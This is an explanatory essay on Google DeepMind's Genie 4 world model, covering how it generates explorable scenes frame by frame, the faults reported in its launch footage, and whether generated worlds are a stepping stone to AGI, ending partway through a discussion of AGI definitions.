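# Is Genie 4 a Stepping Stone to AGI? The Claim and the Objections

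## The October 2026 claim and the objection to it

Genie 4 is an AI model that generates scenes a person can move through, drawing each new view as the person steers. Google DeepMind released it on 27 October 2026 and called the ability to explore such worlds "a key stepping stone on the path to AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI able to do most of the cognitive work that people can do. On 31 October, the technology site TechRadar published an opinion column disputing the link, with a headline to the effect that a machine can produce a convincing imaginary world without understanding the real one.

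That exchange mixes two questions, and answering one would leave the other largely open. The first is whether a system that generates believable scenes therefore understands how the world works. The second is whether an AI that practises in those scenes gets better at acting outside them.

### What Google DeepMind released

A user of Genie 4 types a description of a place, and the model turns it into a three-dimensional scene that the user explores with keyboard controls. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Google introduces cutting-edge Genie 4 world model* that the user can keep typing while the scene runs, for example to change the weather or add objects. The scenes have sound, including characters' speech. In the announcement, *Genie 4*, Hadsell, Rivas and Qi (2026) call the simulation of people the biggest advance. Scenes stay consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as in the previous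 version, Genie 3, according to TechCrunch, as quoted in Slashdot's *Google's Genie 4 World Model Adds Audio, More Realistic Worlds* (2026).

The showcase on Google DeepMind's product page, *Genie 4*, ranges from a skier's view of an alpine course to a countryside whose grass, water and sky are all stained glass. The stained-glass scene doesn't test whether the model represents the real world accurately, and Google doesn't present it as a test. Much of the release is about entertainment.

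The part that bears on AGI is smaller and more tentative. Google is experimenting with Genie 4 as a source of practice material for robots. An engineer gives a short request to Gemini 4 Argon, Google's flagship language model, which expands it into a detailed plan. The steps of the plan go to Genie 4 as text while the scene is running. In Deutscher's example, the request is for a robotic arm to solder two car parts together, and Argon can turn it into dozens of prompts, each several sentences long, for successive stages of the job. More prompts, and more precise ones, produce better footage, which is more useful to developers because they train robot-control models partly on examples of a task done properly. Google DeepMind describes this as early exploration, though it also promises "an infinite playground for robotics simulations".

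At first only a limited group of trusted testers could use the model. On 18 November, *Genie 4 is now available* (Rivas and Kumar, 2026) announced access for eligible subscribers to Google AI Ultra, a paid consumer plan, through a web prototype named Project Genie. So for three weeks most of the public, and probably most of the people who wrote about Genie 4, had to judge it from footage that Google or a few early testers chose to show. The admiring and hostile first reactions therefore equally deserve somewhat less weight.

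### World models, agents and policies

Researchers call a system like Genie 4 a *world model*, meaning a learned system that predicts how an environment will change, including in response to actions. *Project Genie*, Google's post introducing the web prototype, gives much the same definition.

A world model predicts the result of an action. For example, given the position of a cup near the edge of a table and a push, it predicts the cup's next position. After a light push the cup slides a few centimetres, and after a hard one it falls and breaks on the floor. An *agent* is an AI system that observes its surroundings, chooses actions and pursues a goal over many steps, such as a robot that clears tables. The agent's *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns its observations into actions. In the cup example, the policy would take the cup's position and output a push.

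A world model can be part of the agent or stand outside it, and not saying which causes much confusion. Suppose the robot runs through several imagined pushes before it moves its arm, and picks the one that ends with the cup intact. The predictor it uses is an *internal world model*. If a separate system instead generates the table, the cup and the fall while the robot's untrained policy improves by trial and error, that system is an *external simulator*. Google proposes to use Genie 4 as an external simulator. A robot trained this way might learn to handle cups very well without having anything inside it that predicts where a cup will go. Whether an agent with very general abilities could also do without an internal world model is disputed.

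AGI is the loosest of these terms. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, an article for Scientific American, Musser points out that the term began in technical papers and that its meaning has since drifted. This looseness matters more here than in most arguments about AGI. If the term covers only desk work, an agent with no experience of physical objects could qualify, and practice in lifelike surroundings might be unnecessary. If it covers everything a capable person can do, including work in a kitchen or on a building site, an agent would probably need some way to learn about the physical world.

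### The wording of the claim

Google DeepMind makes the claim in two sentences on the product page, under the heading "Towards world simulation". It first describes the ability to explore "an unlimited range of realistic environments" as the stepping stone. It then adds that "training and testing AI agents in truer-to-life environments" brings the company closer to "their successful deployment in the physical world".

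Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) had already used the slogan in *Genie 3*, their August 2025 announcement of the previous model.

The first sentence is more modest than its reputation. The ability to explore that it describes belongs to the explorer, and the next sentence makes clear that Google means AI agents. Google does not write there that Genie 4 is itself a rudimentary general intelligence, or that it understands anything. "Unlimited" refers to the variety of places available. A single visit lasts a few minutes, and the same page lists limitations, including details and objects that change as a scene continues.

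Getting robots to work in the physical world is a fine commercial aim, but it is not the same thing as AGI, and the two sentences give no reason to connect them. The earlier Google post about Project Genie supplies the missing step. According to the post, DeepMind became known for agents built for particular environments, such as chess and Go, but building AGI requires systems that "navigate the diversity of the real world". An agent trained only on chess has had no chance to learn anything else. Engineers can build only so many practice environments by hand, while a generator can make a new one from each text prompt. This is a serious argument, and it does not address whether the generator understands what it draws.

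In the Genie 3 announcement, however, Parker-Holder and Fruchter did refer to understanding, defining world models as AI systems that can use "their understanding of the world" to simulate it. On that definition, a world model generates pictures from an understanding it already has. Critics therefore have a basis for saying that Google credits its generators with a grasp of reality, though the sentence about stepping stones is weak evidence for it.

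### The TechRadar column

Eric Hal Schwartz's column *Google says its new Genie 4 model is a 'key stepping stone'* appeared in TechRadar on 31 October 2026. It opens by calling Genie 4 "an extraordinary piece of technology" that produces experiences hardly anyone would have thought possible a few years ago. But Schwartz objects that Google "seems incapable of announcing an impressive AI achievement without dragging" AGI into it. Schwartz then quotes both of Google's sentences and accepts that there is science behind them, but remains "skeptical — or perhaps cynical."

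Taken alone, the complaint about publicity has little bearing on whether the claim is true, since companies repeat true claims as well as exaggerated ones. The subheading, that impressive simulations are "a long way from human-level intelligence", does not contradict Google either, because a system can be a stepping stone to AGI and still be far from it.

The headline contains the main philosophical objection: "creating convincing fake worlds doesn't mean AI understands the real one". The objection is to inferring that a system understands reality because the scenes it generates convince people. It doesn't require proof that Genie 4 understands nothing, only that convincing scenes could have come about some other way. An animator who has watched hundreds of cups fall can draw one that fools an audience without knowing how much farther a cup half the weight would slide under the same push.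 The audience's reaction to the drawing is therefore only weak evidence of what the animator knows about friction.

The objection is logically hard to fault. How much it weakens Google's argument depends on what counts as understanding, and on whether the argument requires Genie 4 to understand anything.

### Other reactions

Few published replies address the AGI claim itself. Most early coverage treated Genie 4 as a product, and Deutscher does not mention AGI. One of the first Slashdot commenters asked whether Genie 4 was for entertainment, research or prototyping games.

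The fullest of the other critical responses, *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through*, appeared on 30 October in the newsletter Popular AI (2026). It focuses on how far the demonstrations count as evidence, and asks whether Genie 4 keeps track of a world or mainly predicts what the next view should look like. It argues that the continuity errors viewers had spotted in Google's clips show that the model is unreliable, but not that it lacks an internal representation of space, because Google has not published enough about how the model works for outsiders to tell.

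Popular AI also separates *physical plausibility*, or looking right to a viewer, from *physical accuracy*, or matching what an instrument would measure in the real event. One of Google's demonstrations includes a watermelon on a stone plinth. A single clip in which the melon bursts believably would show plausibility. Accuracy would require mass, force and momentum to stay consistent over hundreds of variations on the scene, and Google published no benchmark that compares the model's predictions with measured trajectories. The newsletter proposes some tests. In one, a tester puts an object behind a wall, walks away, and comes back to check that the same object is still in the same place. Another repeats a collision under changed conditions. In a third, an agent picks something up, puts it down, does several other things and returns to it. Each test would count failures over many runs, including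 those a trailer would leave out.

Google's robotics demonstrations include a humanoid that plays checkers in a generated scene. In the same piece, Popular AI also objects that such footage does not show that a robot trained in generated scenes would do as well outside them. This objection would hold even if Genie 4 understood checkers perfectly.

Defenders of the AGI claim are hard to find outside Google. According to the report that Slashdot quotes, Google research director Tejas Kulkarni told reporters to expect more "hybrid world models", in which Gemini writes code and text and Genie turns them into a running simulation. This is a forecast about how Google will build such systems, and it gives no reason to think that they lead to general intelligence. Most of the arguments for and against that idea come from research on world models that predates Genie 4.

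### The claim as four premises

Google never lays out its reasoning step by step. A fair reconstruction, filled in from the company's writing about Genie 3 and Genie 4, has four premises.

Premise 1: General intelligence needs a model of the world.

Premise 2: A generator like Genie 4 supplies one.

Premise 3: Agents can learn in the worlds it generates, or engineers can test them there.

Premise 4: What agents learn in those worlds carries over to reality.

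Conclusion: The ability to explore generated worlds is a step towards AGI.

The TechRadar objection is to Premise 2. If convincing scenes don't prove understanding, then a generator's ability to produce them is not enough to show that it contains a model of the real world. It may only contain a model of what footage of the real world tends to look like.

Premise 1 goes somewhat further than Google's own words, since a system might conceivably navigate a varied world without modelling it. Premise 3 has attracted the least opposition. Google DeepMind says that SIMA, its agent for three-dimensional virtual worlds, could learn new skills in Genie 4's scenes, and presents this as a future application. Popular AI doubts Premise 4 when it asks about real robots. Engineers call this problem the *sim-to-real gap*, meaning the loss of performance when a policy moves from a simulation to the physical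 world. If cups in the generated kitchen slide slightly too far, a robot trained there will learn to push slightly too softly, and a real cup will stop short.

The word "supplies" is also ambiguous. According to premise 1, an intelligent system must itself have an internal world model, but Google proposes to use Genie 4 as an external simulator. The first two premises connect only if the agent acquires its own model by practising in Genie 4's worlds, or if somebody builds the generator into the agent. Premises 3 and 4 do not depend on that connection. Pilots learn from a flight simulator that understands nothing about flying, provided that the simulated aircraft responds to the controls much as a real one would.

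## How Genie 4 generates a world and where it fails

How Genie 4 makes its scenes determines whether they respond to the controls as a real place would. The model generates a moment of video, reads which keys the user is pressing, and generates the next moment to match, with no landscape built in advance. Objects in the scene seem solid only if the model keeps them consistent over thousands of these steps.

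### Generating one frame at a time

Researchers call the method *autoregressive generation*, meaning that a system produces each new piece of output from the pieces it has already produced. Large language models write this way, a word or part of a word at a time, and TechTalks' *The promise and limitations of DeepMind’s Genie 3* (2025) identifies the same mechanism in Genie 3. In a world model the pieces are video frames, and the network has to learn one quantity:

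p(next frame | past frames, action, text)

This is the probability of each possible next frame, given the frames so far, what the user is doing, and the description currently in force. With the cup at the edge of the table, one round goes like this:

1. The system holds the most recent frames, which show the cup and a hand beside it.
2. The user presses the key that moves the hand forward. A text description, say "a sunlit kitchen", is also in force.
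3. The network uses all of this to work out which next frames are likely. Frames with the cup slightly closer to the edge are probable. Frames in which the cup has become a teapot are very improbable.
4. The system samples one frame from that distribution and shows it.
5. The new frame joins the past frames, and the process starts again.

A network learns to sample frames in roughly the right proportions, without listing every possible frame. Parker-Holder and Fruchter give a rate of 24 frames a second for Genie 3. At that rate, generating each frame can take about 42 milliseconds on average, and a two-minute visit needs 2,880 frames.

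Sampling matters because earlier frames rarely determine exactly what the next one should show. If a user turns towards a kitchen wall that no frame has shown yet, there could be a window on it or a fridge in front of it, and a model that averaged the two would produce a blur. Sampling picks one, perhaps the fridge. The fridge then persists only because later frames depend on the ones that show it.

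The same dependence on past frames also carries mistakes forward. If a frame shows the cup's handle on the wrong side, the model bases the next frame on that error. The usual training method makes this worse because during training the past frames come from real video, but afterward the model generates them itself, with small errors.

Google DeepMind has not disclosed Genie 4's architecture, but *拉爆游戏引擎？* (roughly, "Blowing up the game engine?"), a technical analysis from China's Leiphone, describes it as an autoregressive model. That is a safe inference for at least the outer loop, because the model can't generate its response to a key press before the user presses the key. The type of network inside the loop is unknown outside Google.

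### How far back the model can look

A network can take in only a limited number of past frames, so it must guess again at anything those frames don't show. This problem was easy to see in Oasis, a 2024 imitation of the game Minecraft by the companies Decart and Etched. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) found that looking straight up at the sky or down at the ground made Oasis replace the player's surroundings with new ones. When the available frames show only sky, the model has no information about a village below and has to make up new surroundings.

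Google DeepMind's Genie 2, announced in December 2024, could keep some parts of a scene in memory, which Willison thought at least partly solved the problem. Genie 3's memory reaches back up to a minute, according to TechRepublic's *Google's Genie 3 Simulates 3D Worlds for AI Training*. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 generates interactive 3D worlds* reproduces a Google clip of Genie 3 in which a group of trees to the left of an ancient gate is still in place after 20 and 40 seconds, despite the camera's movements. The article says this consistency emerges from the generation itself, without a ready-made 3D model of the place.

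The trees are evidence that the model uses what it has already drawn. But 40 seconds is within its one-minute memory, so the clip can't show what happens to a tree that has been out of sight for longer. To find out, a tester would have to look away for more than a minute and then turn back.

### Learning controls from video without labels

The formula requires an action for every frame, but ordinary video doesn't record actions. Gameplay footage shows the character jump but not the button press. Google DeepMind has published its solution for the first Genie in *Genie: Generative Interactive Environments* (Bruce et al., 2024). It trained the system on about 30,000 hours of internet video of two-dimensional platform games, in which a character runs and jumps between ledges. The system had three parts.

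A *video tokenizer* compressed each frame into tokens, which are entries from a fixed list of visual codes. Predicting a frame's tokens takes much less computation than predicting every pixel.

A *latent action model* filled in the missing button presses by inferring them from the video. In training, an encoder received the past frames and the next frame, and summarised the change by choosing one of eight codes. A decoder then tried to reconstruct the next frame from the past frames and the code alone. One code out of eight carries only three bits, far too little to describe a picture, so the encoder did best by sending whatever most affected the picture and couldn't be predicted from the past frames. In a platform game, the scenery is mostly predictable from the past frames but the player's decision isn't, so the codes came to stand for moves such as running left or jumping.

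A *dynamics model* used the tokens of the past frames and an action code to predict the tokens of the next frame, which the tokenizer turned back into a picture. After training, a person could play by choosing the codes directly, and learned by trial and error what each of the eight did.

Bruce and colleagues also trained a smaller version on videos of robot arms, without the recorded commands, and again got codes with consistent effects. This is some evidence of understanding, because the system learned a usable division between what the player does and what happens anyway without being given labels for which part of the picture a player controls. Still, the training favours any short code that helps to reconstruct the next frame. If the camera often swung unpredictably, a code might come to represent that movement just as readily as a character's jump.

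The first Genie kept 16 frames in memory and generated about one frame a second, which was too slow for serious play. It is unknown whether Genie 4 still uses the first Genie's three parts. The controls had already changed by Genie 2, which replaced the first Genie's eight unlabelled codes with keyboard and mouse actions that players understand immediately (Google DeepMind, 2024).

### From Genie 2 to Genie 4

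Engadget's *Google DeepMind's Genie 3 can dynamically alter the state* notes that picture height rose from 360 lines in Genie 2 to 720 in Genie 3. Genie 3 also lets users change a running scene by typing, a feature Google calls promptable world events. This means that the text in the formula is no longer fixed at the start and can differ from one frame to the next.

Genie 4 is the first of Google's real-time world models to generate its own sound, according to *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* (Gangwar, 2026). The model now has to predict sound as well as pictures, and the two must match. Leiphone points out that the noise of a collision must come when the objects touch, and that a character's speech must fit what has just happened.

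Sources differ on how long a scene holds together, so the headline figures are less certain than they seem. The Chinese technology site ifanr also reports the doubling from one minute to two in *刚刚，谷歌 Genie 4 发布，120 秒的世界却让我看见 AI 的未来* (2026). But Parker-Holder and Fruchter said in 2025 that Genie 3 stayed consistent for "a few minutes", and in November 2026 overfeed.news' *Google DeepMind releases Genie 4 world model to AI Ultra subscribers* (2026) reported that the limit on a Genie 3 scene had risen from 60 seconds to three minutes. Figures for Genie 2 also differ. TechRepublic gives 20 seconds, while Engadget gives a theoretical 60 and adds that errors often appeared much earlier.

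These figures probably measure different things. A product can end a session after a minute to save computing power, even if the model's memory covers a different span and visible errors begin at another time. The later rise to three minutes suggests that Genie 3's one minute was a session limit. If so, "twice as long" may describe how long Google lets people stay. Two minutes is a reasonable working figure for Genie 4, but the doubling is weak evidence that the model has better memory or keeps the scene consistent for longer.

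### What the Gemini models contribute

On the product page, Hadsell and colleagues write that Gemini Omni, Google's model for generating images and video, "anchors simulations in real-world appearance and behavior", but they don't explain how. Omni might have supplied training examples or part of the network, or it might run alongside Genie 4 during a visit. This matters for the claim about world models because, if much of Genie 4's realism comes from Omni, that realism partly reflects the abilities of a video generator that nobody steers.

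According to ifanr and Popular AI, Gemini 3.8 Flash, a language model that also accepts images, breaks a request into steps and checks the frames as they arrive to see whether each step has happened. If the user asks for a waiter to clear a table, Flash might first call for the waiter to walk to the table. When the frames show the waiter there, it calls for the plates to go onto a tray. If a plate falls, Flash can change the plan.

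In one demonstration, Google prompted for a UR5, a common industrial robot arm, dispensing liquid from a pipette into a lab plate. Leiphone observes that the arm can descend, hover over the right well and rise again without dispensing any liquid. Footage of a success and a failure might look nearly the same, so a checker that has only the generated frames must infer whether liquid was dispensed, and it can approve a mistake in the generated video. The prompt also specifies that the liquid sets off "tiny electric sparks". The prompt is an instruction to the generator, so it can include things that would not happen in an ordinary lab plate.

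Speed is another difficulty, because Genie 4 has to keep drawing while Flash is still processing. In Leiphone's example, a virtual motorcycle approaches a red light. Flash detects the light and sends an instruction to slow down, but the motorcycle may already be in the junction when the instruction arrives. Leiphone suggests time-stamping each instruction so that the system can discard outdated ones. Google has not said how it schedules the two models.

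### The checkers experiment

Google's most elaborate demonstration uses Gemini 4 Argon instead of Flash. Apollo, a humanoid robot made by Apptronik, has to play checkers. As with the soldering job, Argon sends its plan step by step as text captions, and Genie 4 depicts Apollo carrying it out.

Leiphone uses the technical name for these captions, *interleaved text captions*, which means that text and video alternate in a single stream. A caption might describe Apollo gripping a piece near the edge of the board, and Genie 4 generates frames of the hand closing on it. A new caption then describes the hand carrying the piece to another square, and the next frames depend on both that caption and everything already drawn. Argon therefore doesn't have to fix the whole sequence in advance, and Genie 4 doesn't redraw the earlier frames each time, which would be far too slow.

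Genie 4 has to change only what each caption calls for. When Apollo moves one piece, the others should stay put, including any hidden by the arm. The hand must also keep holding the piece it gripped under the previous caption. Leiphone offers two conjectures about how Genie 4 might do this. It could represent the pieces implicitly in the network's visual features, which would suit fluid scenes but impose no firm rule that a piece stays a piece. Or it could keep a structured record of each object and its position, and generate pictures that match the record.

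In this experiment, the generator receives a description of what is supposed to happen. In Google's earlier tests with its SIMA agent, by contrast, SIMA chose the actions and Genie 3 generated the consequences. TechRepublic and The Decoder both report that Genie 3 had no information about SIMA's goal. If SIMA walked the wrong way, Genie 3 had no instruction to bring it to its destination anyway.

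According to Google, Argon sends Genie 4 text rather than commands to Apollo's motors, so Apollo's arm moves because a caption describes it moving. The demonstration is therefore good evidence that Argon can direct a long scene and that Genie 4 can follow, but it is almost no evidence about whether a robot's own control program could play checkers. The game also needs a separate check, because footage can look like checkers and still contain an illegal move. Leiphone proposes an independent rule checker to verify the positions, the moves and the result.

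### What a game engine stores

A game engine, the software underneath an ordinary video game, works in the opposite order. It keeps a list of objects with their positions and properties. Each round, it reads the player's input, updates the list according to its rules, and then draws a picture from the list, so a drawing error doesn't alter the game.

For checkers, such a list can be very small. Play uses 32 squares, and each has five possible states because it is empty or holds an ordinary piece or a king of either colour. The whole board therefore fits in about 75 bits, or ten bytes, while a single frame at Genie 3's resolution has more than 900,000 pixels. Unless Genie 4 has a hidden record of the kind Leiphone imagines, it has to recover those ten bytes from the pictures repeatedly, while a robot's hand passes in front of the board.

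Popular AI gives the example of a locked door. In a conventional game, the door stays locked when the player walks away because the engine has stored that fact. A purely generated world has no such record, so when the player returns, the model has to infer from earlier frames whether the door was locked, even though a locked door usually looks exactly like an unlocked one.

The engine's reliability takes labour, because somebody has to build every object and write the rules for what it can do. A melon in a game bursts only if a programmer has provided for it, whereas Genie 4 can attempt a melon, a satin river or a room of porcelain animals from a paragraph of text. Perfect memory also doesn't guarantee correct physics, since plenty of games let characters change direction in mid-air and the engine computes the movement flawlessly every time.

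Google also uses explicit simulation. Two weeks before Genie 4 appeared, Rao (2026) described in *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics* how Argon built a working copy of a pedal bin in MuJoCo, a simulator that calculates forces, joints and contacts, so that Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, could learn to step on the pedal and throw away soda cans. The same post lists "closed-loop steering of video world models" among Argon's uses, meaning that Argon observes the result of each instruction and adjusts the next. Google's robotics work therefore includes both approaches, and it seems natural to combine them by having an engine track the state of the world and a generator draw it.

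Combining them can produce conflicts. In a hypothetical example from Leiphone, a log records a door as closed while the model draws it open. The log may be out of date, or the picture may have drifted, and the system has to determine which is correct before the next frame appears.

### Faults that Google admits and viewers found

Google concedes on its product page that visual details and *object permanence* can drift. Object permanence means that an object keeps its identity, place and state while it is out of view. Hadsell and colleagues write that drift is more noticeable when users stay longer, make several complicated text edits, or move around the scene, all of which they would want to do in an explorable world.

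Google DeepMind also lists complex interactions between several independent characters as unsolved, and says the model doesn't reproduce real places with perfect accuracy. Legible writing often appears only if the opening description includes it, and the sound can be inaccurate. *Create your own worlds*, Google DeepMind's earlier page for Genie 3, gives the limits on real places, writing and the length of a visit in almost the same words, so Google did not consider those three problems solved in Genie 4.

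Viewers posted specific faults they found in the launch footage on the discussion site Hacker News, and Popular AI collected three of them. These are informal observations from short clips, and nobody has counted how often such faults occur.

In a flight on a dragon's back, a second castle appears as the camera moves. The prompt that seems to match this scene specifies one huge castle, so the second departs from the prompt. But this is the weakest evidence of a memory error among the three cases, because the dragon is supposed to fly through the mountains at 140 kilometres an hour, and a rider moving that fast could reach another castle without the first having changed.

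A castle tower that changes from square to round is a better example, since stone towers don't change shape. The viewer who noticed it placed the change between about 0:29 and 0:40. Eleven seconds is well within the one-minute memory reported for Genie 3, and Genie 4's memory is presumably no shorter. Unless an edit removed some time in between, the model probably had the information available and failed to use it, so more memory might not have helped.

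The third case comes from a scene of two lovers on a motorcycle outside Hong Kong, in which the driver starts without a helmet and later has one. Google's prompt specifies a bareheaded male driver and a female passenger with a helmet, in one continuous shot with their faces dominating the foreground. If the clip followed that instruction, the driver's head was in plain view most of the time, so the error was not strictly a failure of object permanence, which concerns things that are out of view. The model may have applied the passenger's helmet to the driver because the prompt included both "helmet" and "no helmet," but the footage alone can't confirm this.

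Google shortened its demonstration sequences, as Popular AI also notes, so the clips don't show how a full two minutes usually goes. Viewers found faults even in footage chosen for the launch, which suggests that faults are more common in ordinary output, though how much more common is unknown.

### Tests by early users

People with early access mostly tested the range of worlds the model could generate. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, asked for a neo-Gothic brutalist city inhabited by robots and horses. According to ifanr, Genie 4 generated it from this one-line prompt within a minute, and Mollick then added a dragon and a friendly otter while the scene was running. Justine Moore, an investor at the venture capital firm a16z, explored a generated city in a demonstration that Moore jokingly called "GTA Waymo", after the Grand Theft Auto games and the driverless taxi company.

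These trials are useful because the users, not Google, chose the prompts. They show that the model can handle an odd request and add new characters partway through, but they provide very little evidence about permanence. Leaving the otter behind a building and going back for it, as in the test Popular AI proposes, would have been more informative. Tim Simmons, who makes videos as Theoretically Media, addressed scale, consistency and the limits of interaction in an early-access demonstration that Popular AI recommends.

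Subscribers have had access since November, so they could run a more systematic test. They could test Google's three conditions separately by standing still for two minutes, then standing still for two minutes while making five text edits, then walking in a loop for two minutes. Comparing the number of altered objects in each case would show which condition causes the changes. Each case would need several runs, because every run generates a different world.

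### How small errors add up

A simple calculation shows why the rate matters so much. Assume that in any given second there is a 0.5% chance that some important object changes its identity, as when a square tower turns round. The figure is invented, and nobody has published a measured one. Assume also that each second is independent of the others. The chance of getting through one second without an error is then 0.995, and the chance of getting through a two-minute visit is

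0.995^120 ≈ 0.55

A model with a 99.5% chance of being right each second would generate two minutes without an error only about 55% of the time. The chance would be 74% for one minute, 22% for five minutes and 5% for ten. To have a 90% chance of generating ten minutes without an error, the model would need an error rate of about 0.018% per second, roughly 28 times lower than the 0.5% assumed here.

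The number of objects matters in the same way, so a game engine's ten stored bytes help most when there are many objects. A game of checkers starts with 24 pieces. If each piece independently had a 0.5% chance per second of changing colour or square by mistake, the chance that all 24 stayed correct for two minutes would be less than one in a million.

Real errors are unlikely to be independent. Google says that drift becomes more noticeable the longer a simulation runs, which suggests that the error rate rises and that the figures for long visits are too optimistic. But a scene can also become stable again after an error, in a slightly different form. Once the tower has become round, the recent frames all show a round tower, so the model will tend to keep it round.

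Testers could replace the invented rate with a real one fairly easily. A hundred two-minute runs would measure the share of clean ones to within about ten percentage points either way. How high that share needs to be depends on the use. A film director trying out camera angles can tolerate a round tower. But if a car part changes shape halfway through the soldering job, the footage shows a robot finishing work on a different part from the one it started with, which is a bad example for a control program to learn from.

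## What "a stepping stone to AGI" can mean

Whether a misshapen car part counts against Google's claim depends on what the claim is. A reader could take "a key stepping stone on the path to AGI" in at least three ways:

- *Necessary*: nobody can build AGI without models that generate explorable worlds.
- *Helpful*: such models bring AGI sooner than it would otherwise come.
- *Partial achievement*: such a model is itself an early form of general intelligence.

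The metaphor best suits the helpful reading. A stepping stone makes a stream easier to cross, but there may also be a bridge, and the stone is not part of the far bank. Still, the readings are easy to confuse, and evidence against one may not count against the other two.

### Evidence that would refute each reading

An AGI whose builders never used a model like Genie would refute the necessary reading. Until somebody builds an AGI, only indirect evidence is available. If agents trained on text, hand-built simulators and recordings of real robots kept becoming more general, necessity would look less likely. An AGI that did train in generated worlds wouldn't prove that such worlds were necessary, just as the Wright brothers' first aeroplane didn't prove that aeroplanes must be made of wood and cloth.

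This reading is about external simulators, so arguments that intelligence requires an internal world model do not by themselves make Genie 4 necessary.

To test the helpful reading, researchers could train two copies of an agent on the same budget, one in generated worlds and the other in hand-built simulators and on recordings of real robots, then give both unfamiliar tasks. A fair budget would include the cost of building the generator, since Google could have spent that money on robots. If the copy trained in generated worlds did no better, and the result held for several successive generators, that would be strong evidence against the helpful reading. Calling a model "key" is a stronger claim than calling it helpful, because a model that brought AGI forward by two weeks would be helpful but hardly key.

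To test the partial-achievement reading, testers would examine the generator itself. If Genie 4 could draw a sliding cup correctly but couldn't use what it had learned to answer a question about the cup or choose how hard to push it, its skill would be narrow. A defender could reply that one part of a general intelligence need not do the work of the others, just as the brain's visual areas don't do its planning. That reply makes this reading almost impossible to refute unless somebody lists the parts of general intelligence in advance, which a definition should do.

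### The slogan from 2024 to 2026

The reasoning predates the slogan. In *Genie 2*, published in December 2024, Parker-Holder, Ball and colleagues wrote that a lack of rich and varied environments had held back the training of more general embodied agents, meaning agents that act through a real or simulated body. They believed Genie 2 was "the path to solving a structural problem" of training such agents safely, with the "breadth and generality required to progress towards AGI". This wording comes closest to the necessary reading. Strictly, AGI requires only breadth and generality here, but "the path" leaves little room for another way to get them.

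The phrase "stepping stone" appeared with Genie 3 in August 2025. Parker-Holder and Fruchter called world models a stepping stone to AGI because developers can use them to give agents an "unlimited curriculum" of simulated environments. A curriculum here is a series of training tasks, and the Genie 2 post had already promised a "limitless" one. Later in the Genie 3 post, they wrote that they expected the technology to play "a critical role as we push toward AGI". According to Engadget, both researchers used the phrase at the press briefing for Genie 3's improvements over Genie 2, which are much narrower in scope than world models in general.

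The Genie 3 team hedged the slogan slightly in its keynote abstract for NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference. The team put "We believe that" in front of it and gave the same reason in the next sentence. Philip Ball and Stephen Spencer reused the abstract word for word for a workshop talk.

On its Genie 3 product page, Google DeepMind changed the stepping stone from world models to the possibility of exploring an unlimited range of realistic environments. The page also adds a result, "enabling AI agents capable of reasoning, problem solving, and real-world actions". This version of the claim is the most ambitious and the least explained. Practice in a generated kitchen could plausibly teach an agent to carry a cup, but the page gives no argument for why it would teach the agent to reason.

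On the Genie 4 product page, Google DeepMind kept the new subject but replaced the clause about reasoning and problem solving with the sentence about training and testing agents for the physical world. It therefore promises less than it did in the previous version of the claim. Google DeepMind reused much of the other wording. Elsewhere on its site, it describes Genie 4 as generating an "unprecedented diversity of interactive environments", a phrase from the Genie 3 announcement.

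Across these versions, Google's statements mostly support the helpful reading. They all give the same reason, that agents can be trained in generated worlds, which makes the generator a means to an end. The phrase "critical role" suggests that the generator is necessary. So does the January 2026 post on Project Genie, in which Google wrote that building AGI "requires" systems that can navigate the diversity of the real world. But that requirement applies to the system doing the navigating, and Google presents Genie 3 as its way to meet the challenge, without ruling out others.

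There is less support for the partial-achievement reading. The Genie 3 product page credits world models with a "deep understanding of physical environments", and the NeurIPS abstract credits Genie 3 with a "rich understanding of the world", but the argument about AGI that follows in each is about agents. The Genie 4 product page doesn't credit the model with understanding, and it credits the Gemini models with the "complex reasoning" that helps keep a scene coherent.

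Some of the confusion comes from press coverage. In *Google DeepMind's Genie 3 Simulates 3D Worlds for AI Training*, Jackson (2025) defined AGI as human-level cognitive ability and wrote that to achieve it, agents "must be trained in simulations that follow the laws of physics". Google had written that world models make such training possible. Jackson described a helpful tool as a necessary one, and the article's definition of AGI gives no reason to think it is necessary.

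### What the repetition shows

The phrase "a stepping stone to AGI" fits Genie 3 and Genie 4 equally well, so readers learn almost nothing from the October 2026 sentence about what is new in Genie 4. The phrase works better as a description of a research programme, because the underlying problem, too few environments, has stayed the same since 2024 while the generator has clearly improved. The full-quality version of Genie 2 did not run in real time, and the faster version had worse pictures. Genie 3 ran in real time, and Genie 4 added sound.

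A programme aimed at AGI should also show progress in the agents, but the announcements have changed much less on this point. In 2024, Google said Genie 2 "could enable future agents" to train in new worlds. Its researchers put their SIMA agent into a generated scene and told it to open a blue door and then a red one. They also used the agent to test the simulator, sending it behind a house to see whether the scene stayed consistent. In 2025, Parker-Holder and Fruchter ran SIMA in Genie 3's worlds to check whether those worlds were suitable for "future agent training". The Genie 4 page still lists such training under "Future applications".

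Nearly two years on, the announcements still describe the main benefit as a future one. This is only weak evidence against the word "key", because product announcements are a poor record of research and a laboratory may publish its training results elsewhere.

### Claims that AGI has already arrived

Calling Genie 4 a stepping stone to AGI makes sense only if AGI has not yet been reached, and some industry leaders had already said that it had. On 8 September 2026, seven weeks before the Genie 4 release, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang announced that "AGI has arrived" (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, Fox Business). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a model with major improvements in coding and research, prompted the announcement. According to *The AGI Inquisition* (Monroe, 2026), an essay hostile to the industry, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman made a similar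 statement about entering an "age of AGI".

Kanchwala notes in *'AGI Has Arrived'* that researchers dispute whether AGI has arrived. If Huang is right that it has, the necessary reading is false, unless OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra in worlds like Genie's. The helpful reading would also be out of date, since nothing can speed up an event that has already happened. Google and Huang can both be right only if they mean different things by AGI.

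### AGI as cognitive ability

The most exact recent definition of AGI excludes physical abilities. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each of them. The paper takes its list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built from about a century of test results. Ten abilities, including reasoning, memory and visual processing, each contribute up to 10 points, so an AGI would score 100. By this measure, GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57.

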